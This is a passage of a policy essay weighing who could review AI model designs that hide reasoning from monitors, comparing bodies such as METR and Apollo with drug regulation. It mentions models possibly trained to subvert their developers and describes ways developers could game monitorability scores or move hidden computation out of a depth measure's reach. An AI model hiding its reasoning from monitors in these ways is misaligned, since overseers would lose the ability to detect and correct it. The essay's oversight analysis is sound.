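| Body | Access to secret designs | Expertise | Independence from the developer | Power to refuse |
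|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and British testing institutes | What developers agree to share | Strong, especially in security | Strong | None |
| EU's AI Office | Can demand documents and source code | Enforcement experience only since August 2026 | Strong | Only after release |
| Outside evaluators | Set by agreement with each company | Strong | Partial, because they need the company's cooperation | None |
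| Company boards | Full | The company's own staff | Weak | Full |
| Platform operators | Good for open models, poor for closed ones | Varies | Varies, as some have invested in developers | Only on their own platform |

### Why drug approval is hard to copy

Carpenter and Ezell describe the conditions that let drug regulators do their job. The regulator can identify the companies that develop drugs and knows when they run trials. It also knows most of what could go wrong. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, and doctors have standard ways to measure the damage. A company would struggle to sell a drug in secret, partly because insurers generally pay only for listed drugs.

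An AI model is harder to define as a product than a drug is. A drug's molecule stays the same after approval, but a company can retrain an approved model or connect it to new software, and either can change the risks. It is also unclear whether a new model with the same architecture and data as an approved one should count as new. The definition also affects which reports a regulator can combine as evidence. Reports from thousands of patients can be combined because they all took the same drug, but reports about a hundred modified versions of a model may describe a hundred different products.

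A rule about architecture would avoid some of this difficulty. The law could treat a design as new if its opaque serial depth exceeds a set level or if it passes activations along a new route. Ordinary retraining would then require new tests of the trained model but not a new design review. The regulator would still have to settle disputed cases such as DiffusionGemma.

Reviewers also can't test for dangers they haven't imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare adversarial testing of AI to the stress tests that financial regulators ran before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Similarly, an auditor who can find 14 kinds of planted behaviour may miss other kinds.

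Government agencies in the United States employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, and nothing similar exists for AI. Even experienced regulators have trouble enforcing conditions. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do follow-up studies. A body that approved a model on condition that its developer keep testing monitorability could face the same problem.

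Drug regulators' use of surrogate endpoints may transfer well to reviewing model architectures. The FDA often approves drugs based on these endpoints, which are measurements that stand in for the outcome people care about. For example, a trial can show that a drug shrinks tumours long before it can show that patients live longer. Opaque serial depth and monitorability scores would also be surrogates, standing in for whether a model does serious harm that nobody notices in time. But a surrogate is useful only if it predicts the outcome, and nobody has yet measured how well depth predicts undetected misbehaviour.

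A government could collect that evidence before it created a veto, by requiring developers to report depth, test results and incidents. American drug regulation developed in similar stages. A 1906 law let the government inspect drugs and remove them from the market. Congress added review before sale in the 1930s and required proof of effectiveness in 1962. *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Carpenter 2024), an early draft of the same analysis, suggests that AI rules may be easier to reverse than rules in other fields, which would make experiments less risky. Carpenter and Ezell caution that learning by trial is a poor strategy if the worst harm comes early and cannot be undone.

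Governments already employ some of the necessary experts. OpenAI has voluntary agreements with the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes how early access to ChatGPT Agent helped CAISI's team understand the system's architecture. The team later found two previously unknown security flaws and combined them with other methods into an attack that worked about half the time. These specialists could probably learn to review designs for hidden reasoning, but they lack the legal right to see the designs and the power to act on what they find.

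### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators employee-level access. Anthropic announced in October that it had begun with METR. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, the six researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic has given up the right to block METR's reports, but it can ask METR to remove a few kinds of information, including details of model architecture.

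Under that exception, if METR found that a new design hides much more reasoning than earlier ones, Anthropic could remove the details others would need to check the finding. METR may say what kind of information is missing and whether it agrees with the removal. A government reviewer could avoid the problem by reading the full report in confidence, as bank supervisors do with banks' confidential information.

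OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Mowshowitz collected the terms:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training encouraged models to subvert their developers' intentions, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it if they did.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with access to saved versions of the model.
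- Transluce will spend six weeks assessing the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire will analyse models' internal activity during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

Apollo's project comes closest to the question of monitorability, but none of the four is a review of a new architecture before training.

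Apollo's agreement with OpenAI shows how much the details of such terms can affect what the public learns. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it (an attestation) or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, an engineer might mention that a prototype carries activations from one token to the next. Apollo could publish this if it found the feature in source code it was allowed to see. Otherwise it would need OpenAI's confirmation, and if OpenAI declined, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined and how this limited the conclusions.

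OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may speak to freely. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objects that it is employees who tell outside assessors what the assessors have missed. She also points out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time.

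Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can set different terms for each assessor and has the final say on much of what they investigate. This criticism is fair if the assessments are meant to replace a regulator, but less serious if OpenAI treats them as a pilot, since Apollo can at least publish a list of the questions it could not answer.

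Money and career prospects can also compromise independence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. METR takes no money from AI developers, but Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that a METR researcher received a job offer from Anthropic during METR's study of the company, and declined it. METR's updated policy would now require that person to withdraw from the project. A public regulator would need similar rules, since it would recruit from the same small group of experts and probably pay them less than the companies do.

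### What METR's access achieved

METR's reviews of Anthropic show what outsiders can learn with different levels of access. Anthropic concluded in its August 2026 risk report that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, working only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or cut their review but removed nothing.

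Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, mainly because its models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They saw examples withheld from the public version, which made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have concluded.

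If a model is safe mainly because it is weak, the evidence for its safety will stop applying as its successors become more capable. An approving body would therefore need to ask which part of a developer's argument would still hold for the next model.

METR had much more access for a second study, in which four researchers spent 11 weeks examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed a threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning. METR published the review on 5 November, almost four months after that date, and had no power to require a response.

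Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the public version of that study. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the details could help competitors speed up too. The same conflict would arise with architecture, because the details that explain why a design hides reasoning may also explain why it is efficient.

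These terms are still better than some earlier ones. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI let it read the model's raw chain of thought, but METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its account before publication.

More access would not settle every question. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that talk of auditing is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might undermine human control. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity. An accountant can check a company's books against accounting rules, but a reviewer of an AI model often has to decide what counts as a good argument before checking whether the company has made one. Calculating depth is an exception, because two reviewers using the same method on the same code should get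 the same number.

### When the developer approves its own model

A company's leaders have access to all of its work and the authority to stop any of it. OpenAI explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that a model must pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff and another before release. It has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough, with evidence for each step. A safety case could include the claim that monitors would catch dangerous reasoning, and reviewers could reject the case if a new architecture undermined that claim.

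OpenAI also has a Safety and Security Committee that governs safety practices across the company. Its members sit on the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. One of them is Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who argues that AI development should probably slow down now, according to the introduction to *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026). So a company can put a strong critic in a position of authority. But the foundation also owns a large stake in the company and benefits when the company's products succeed.

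At Anthropic, executives, the board and a separate trust can veto major advances in capability. But Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company can change its policy at any time. A policy on architecture would have the same weakness, since a company could relax it just when a promising design failed the review.

The conflict of interest exists even if everyone on the board is honest. Suppose a company worth $100 billion could earn $2 billion by releasing a model that has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The company cannot lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss is at most

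1% × $100 billion = $1 billion

and the release looks profitable. The expected damage to everyone is $10 billion. A board that considered only the company's finances would approve a model that the public should refuse.

OpenAI assessed the risks of its own model, GPT-6.2 Astra, before releasing it. The company had written the risk thresholds, and it decided that the model met its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. It then chose the safeguards and judged them sufficient. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI for reporting that Astra had also reached its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, a first for a public release. Honest disclosure of this kind helps outsiders, but the company selling the model still decides whether it is safe enough to release.

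Companies sometimes hold models back. Amodei says Anthropic had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger cybersecurity safeguards. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* quotes Amodei's estimate that the delay probably lost the company much of a several-month lead. But Anthropic delayed because of what the models could do. There is no comparable public case of a company dropping a finished model because nobody understood it. A board is more likely to act at the design stage, when little money is at stake.

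### What platforms check

Platform operators can refuse a model without any new law, but most check for things other than explainability or interpretability. Hugging Face lets people publish models without prior review. It scans files for malware and encourages uploaders to describe a model's uses and limits on a "model card". Cloud marketplaces typically vet sellers and scan software for known security flaws. Apple reviews each app before it appears in the App Store, largely for privacy, safety and content. An app can pass even if its maker doesn't understand how the model behind it works.

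Hospitals come closer to approving models. At Duke Health in North Carolina, a committee reviews algorithms before they guide patient care. Before doctors act on a new algorithm's predictions, staff may run it silently and compare its predictions with what happens to patients. Local tests like this can uncover serious failures. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan found that a widely used alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, had missed about two-thirds of the patients who developed it. But these tests measure performance, and a hospital that buys a closed product can rarely examine its design.

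With open weights, a platform could run a depth calculator on the model's code, apply published monitorability tests, and measure what the model can do without a chain of thought. It could show the results next to the download button or refuse to host models beyond a certain depth. It still could not tell from the weights whether the developer had penalised incriminating reasoning during training, and a developer it refused could post the files elsewhere.

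Carpenter and Ezell doubt that companies which deploy other firms' models could test them as rigorously as the developers can, because the deployers have fewer experts and less information. They think companies that rent out computing power could help in a different way, by noticing very large training runs that developers had not reported. But the largest of these companies have a financial interest in the developers. Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic.

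### Whether approval would slow progress without adding safety

Two American policy analysts argued against government approval of AI models in May 2026, when the White House was considering it. In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Castro notes that developers produce new models within months, while safety reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years. He also expects officials to use approval power for political ends and foreign developers to keep releasing models that anyone can download.

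Delay is a strong objection to a full investigation of every model. METR's study of Anthropic took 11 weeks, about as long as the gap between the releases of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Delay is a much weaker objection to a design review, because calculating a design's depth takes a few hours at most. If only unusually deep designs needed a longer review, most models would face almost no delay.

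Political misuse is a danger, particularly if the law lets officials refuse any model they consider unsafe. A published numerical limit would leave them less discretion. Governments can also interfere without an approval regime, as the United States did when it used export controls against Anthropic's Claude models. A formal process would at least give the developer a standard to meet and a decision to appeal.

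Castro is right that an American refusal would not remove a foreign model from the internet. Carpenter and Ezell likewise think approval would need international coordination, but they don't assume countries would compete to have the weakest rules. European drug regulators were once more lenient than the FDA but became stricter, and many observers now consider them the more demanding of the two.

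Lyons (2026) raises a deeper objection in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, published by the American Enterprise Institute. He argues that a drug's chemical properties are fixed and its risks can be measured, but nobody can estimate the probability of an AI failure that nobody has thought of. He concludes that a government certificate would give people a false sense of security. He would rely instead on companies' self-interest and on lawsuits after harm occurs.

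This is a good argument against certifying a model as safe. It is weaker against a body that certifies something narrower, such as that a design stays within a depth limit, provided people don't mistake this for a promise of safety. Lawsuits also depend on evidence of what went wrong, and an injured person would find it harder to prove that the developer was at fault if the model kept no readable record of its reasoning. Liability may therefore work worst for the most opaque models.

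Lyons also argues that large companies can afford approval more easily than start-ups, so a licence would protect them from competition. A government could exempt models trained with less computing power, which would spare most small firms. However, Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval works best in an industry with few companies, because the regulator can keep track of them all. A regulator might therefore find its job easier if the rules drove competitors out, which is a reason to keep the rules narrow and the cost of applying low.

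### Whether full explanation asks too much

The policy writer Dean Ball thinks regulators may want something neural networks cannot provide. In *On AI "Black Boxes"*, he responds to a Senate roadmap that suggested opaque AI might be unacceptable where the law requires a clear understanding of a system. He argues that a network's behaviour comes from a training process that searches for whatever works, rather than from developers designing it piece by piece, so it need not follow any plan that people would recognise.

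Ball draws on Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility. Some calculations have shortcuts. For example, one can add the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 by calculating 1,000 × 1,001 / 2 = 500,500. An irreducible calculation has none, so even someone who knows every rule must run every step to learn the result. If much of a neural network's computation is irreducible, its weights and activations could be fully visible and still have no simple explanation. Wolfram suspects that forcing networks to be understandable would make them less powerful.

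OpenAI's sparse transformers support this, because they need a lot of computing power. But Steerling-8B, in which only the last step is readable, lost much less performance, so the size of the tradeoff depends on how much of the model people want to understand.

Ball concludes that rules that require perfect explainability will hold up poorly over time. That is probably right, but the more promising criteria don't depend on it. An auditor can count the steps between readable tokens, or measure how often a monitor catches misbehaviour, without fully explaining the network. Ball also expects engineers to make these systems fairly predictable. And if networks will always be partly unreadable inside, the written chain of thought becomes more valuable, which strengthens the case for controlling designs that would bypass it.

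His argument is harder to answer when someone must be given the true reasons for a decision, as when a lender refuses a loan. If no explanation of a network's reasoning would make sense to a borrower, the lender cannot meet that duty by studying the network for longer. It would have to use a simpler model or persuade lawmakers to accept something less than the actual reason.

### Competition between developers

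Supporters of a common rule argue that companies cannot protect readable reasoning without one. Suppose two developers have equal shares of the market, and a less readable design would cut training costs by 10%. If only one adopts it, that developer can charge less and win customers. If both adopt it, they return to equal shares, but both models are harder to monitor. Each has a reason to switch whatever the other does, even if both would prefer that neither did.

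Looped models may offer savings of about this size. Amodei's account of the past year also suggests that caution can hurt a company commercially. He cites the delay to Mythos and says that rivals have advertised looser restrictions on biology questions to win customers from Anthropic.

Competition will not necessarily push every developer towards opaque designs. Readable reasoning helps engineers find faults, and customers such as banks may pay for it. OpenAI says its leading models are still not vastly deeper than GPT-4. If so, several years of intense competition have not yet produced the extreme designs that critics fear, at least at that company. But some of the benefits of readability go to the public, and developers will tend to undervalue those. A shared limit would correct this only if it covered the main competitors. Otherwise, developers outside it would gain the advantage that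 the others had given up.

### Gaming a published metric

Any published pass mark gives developers a target. This can be useful, because a developer who removes a hidden channel to meet a depth limit has done what the rule intended. It becomes a problem when the score improves but the property it is meant to measure does not, as happened after Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning. Cotra makes a similar point about alignment benchmarks, where it is hard to tell whether training improved the models' behaviour or only their benchmark scores.

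A developer can inflate a score without training on the test at all. Suppose it trains 20 versions of a model, each with a true monitorability score of 0.65, and chance moves each measured score up or down by about 0.05 (one standard deviation). The highest of 20 such measurements is on average about 1.87 standard deviations above the true score:

0.65 + 1.87 × 0.05 ≈ 0.74

If the pass mark is 0.70, the developer will usually have a version that reaches it, although none of the versions deserves to pass. If a reviewer tested the chosen version again on new questions, it would score about 0.65 on average. The body should therefore run the deciding test itself, with questions the developer has not seen. Keeping the questions secret makes the result harder for outsiders to check, so the body could publish each set after use and write new ones.

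Measuring depth involves no error that a developer could exploit, but a developer could still move hidden computation somewhere the definition does not count, such as into many agents that exchange activations. A governing body would reduce the incentive to do this if it also measured what the whole system could do without readable text.

No set of tests will stop a company determined to get around them. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in protest and argued that the industry needs to change its culture as well as its rules. Mowshowitz, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, agrees and doubts that any rule can withstand people who want to game it. A governing body cannot measure a company's culture as it can measure depth, but it could protect employees who report a misleading application, and it could refuse to consider further designs from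 the company that submitted it. Carpenter and Ezell observe that drug companies have a strong incentive to behave well because they will need the same regulator's approval for their next product. AI developers release new models far more often, so the threat of a slower or stricter review next time could be powerful.
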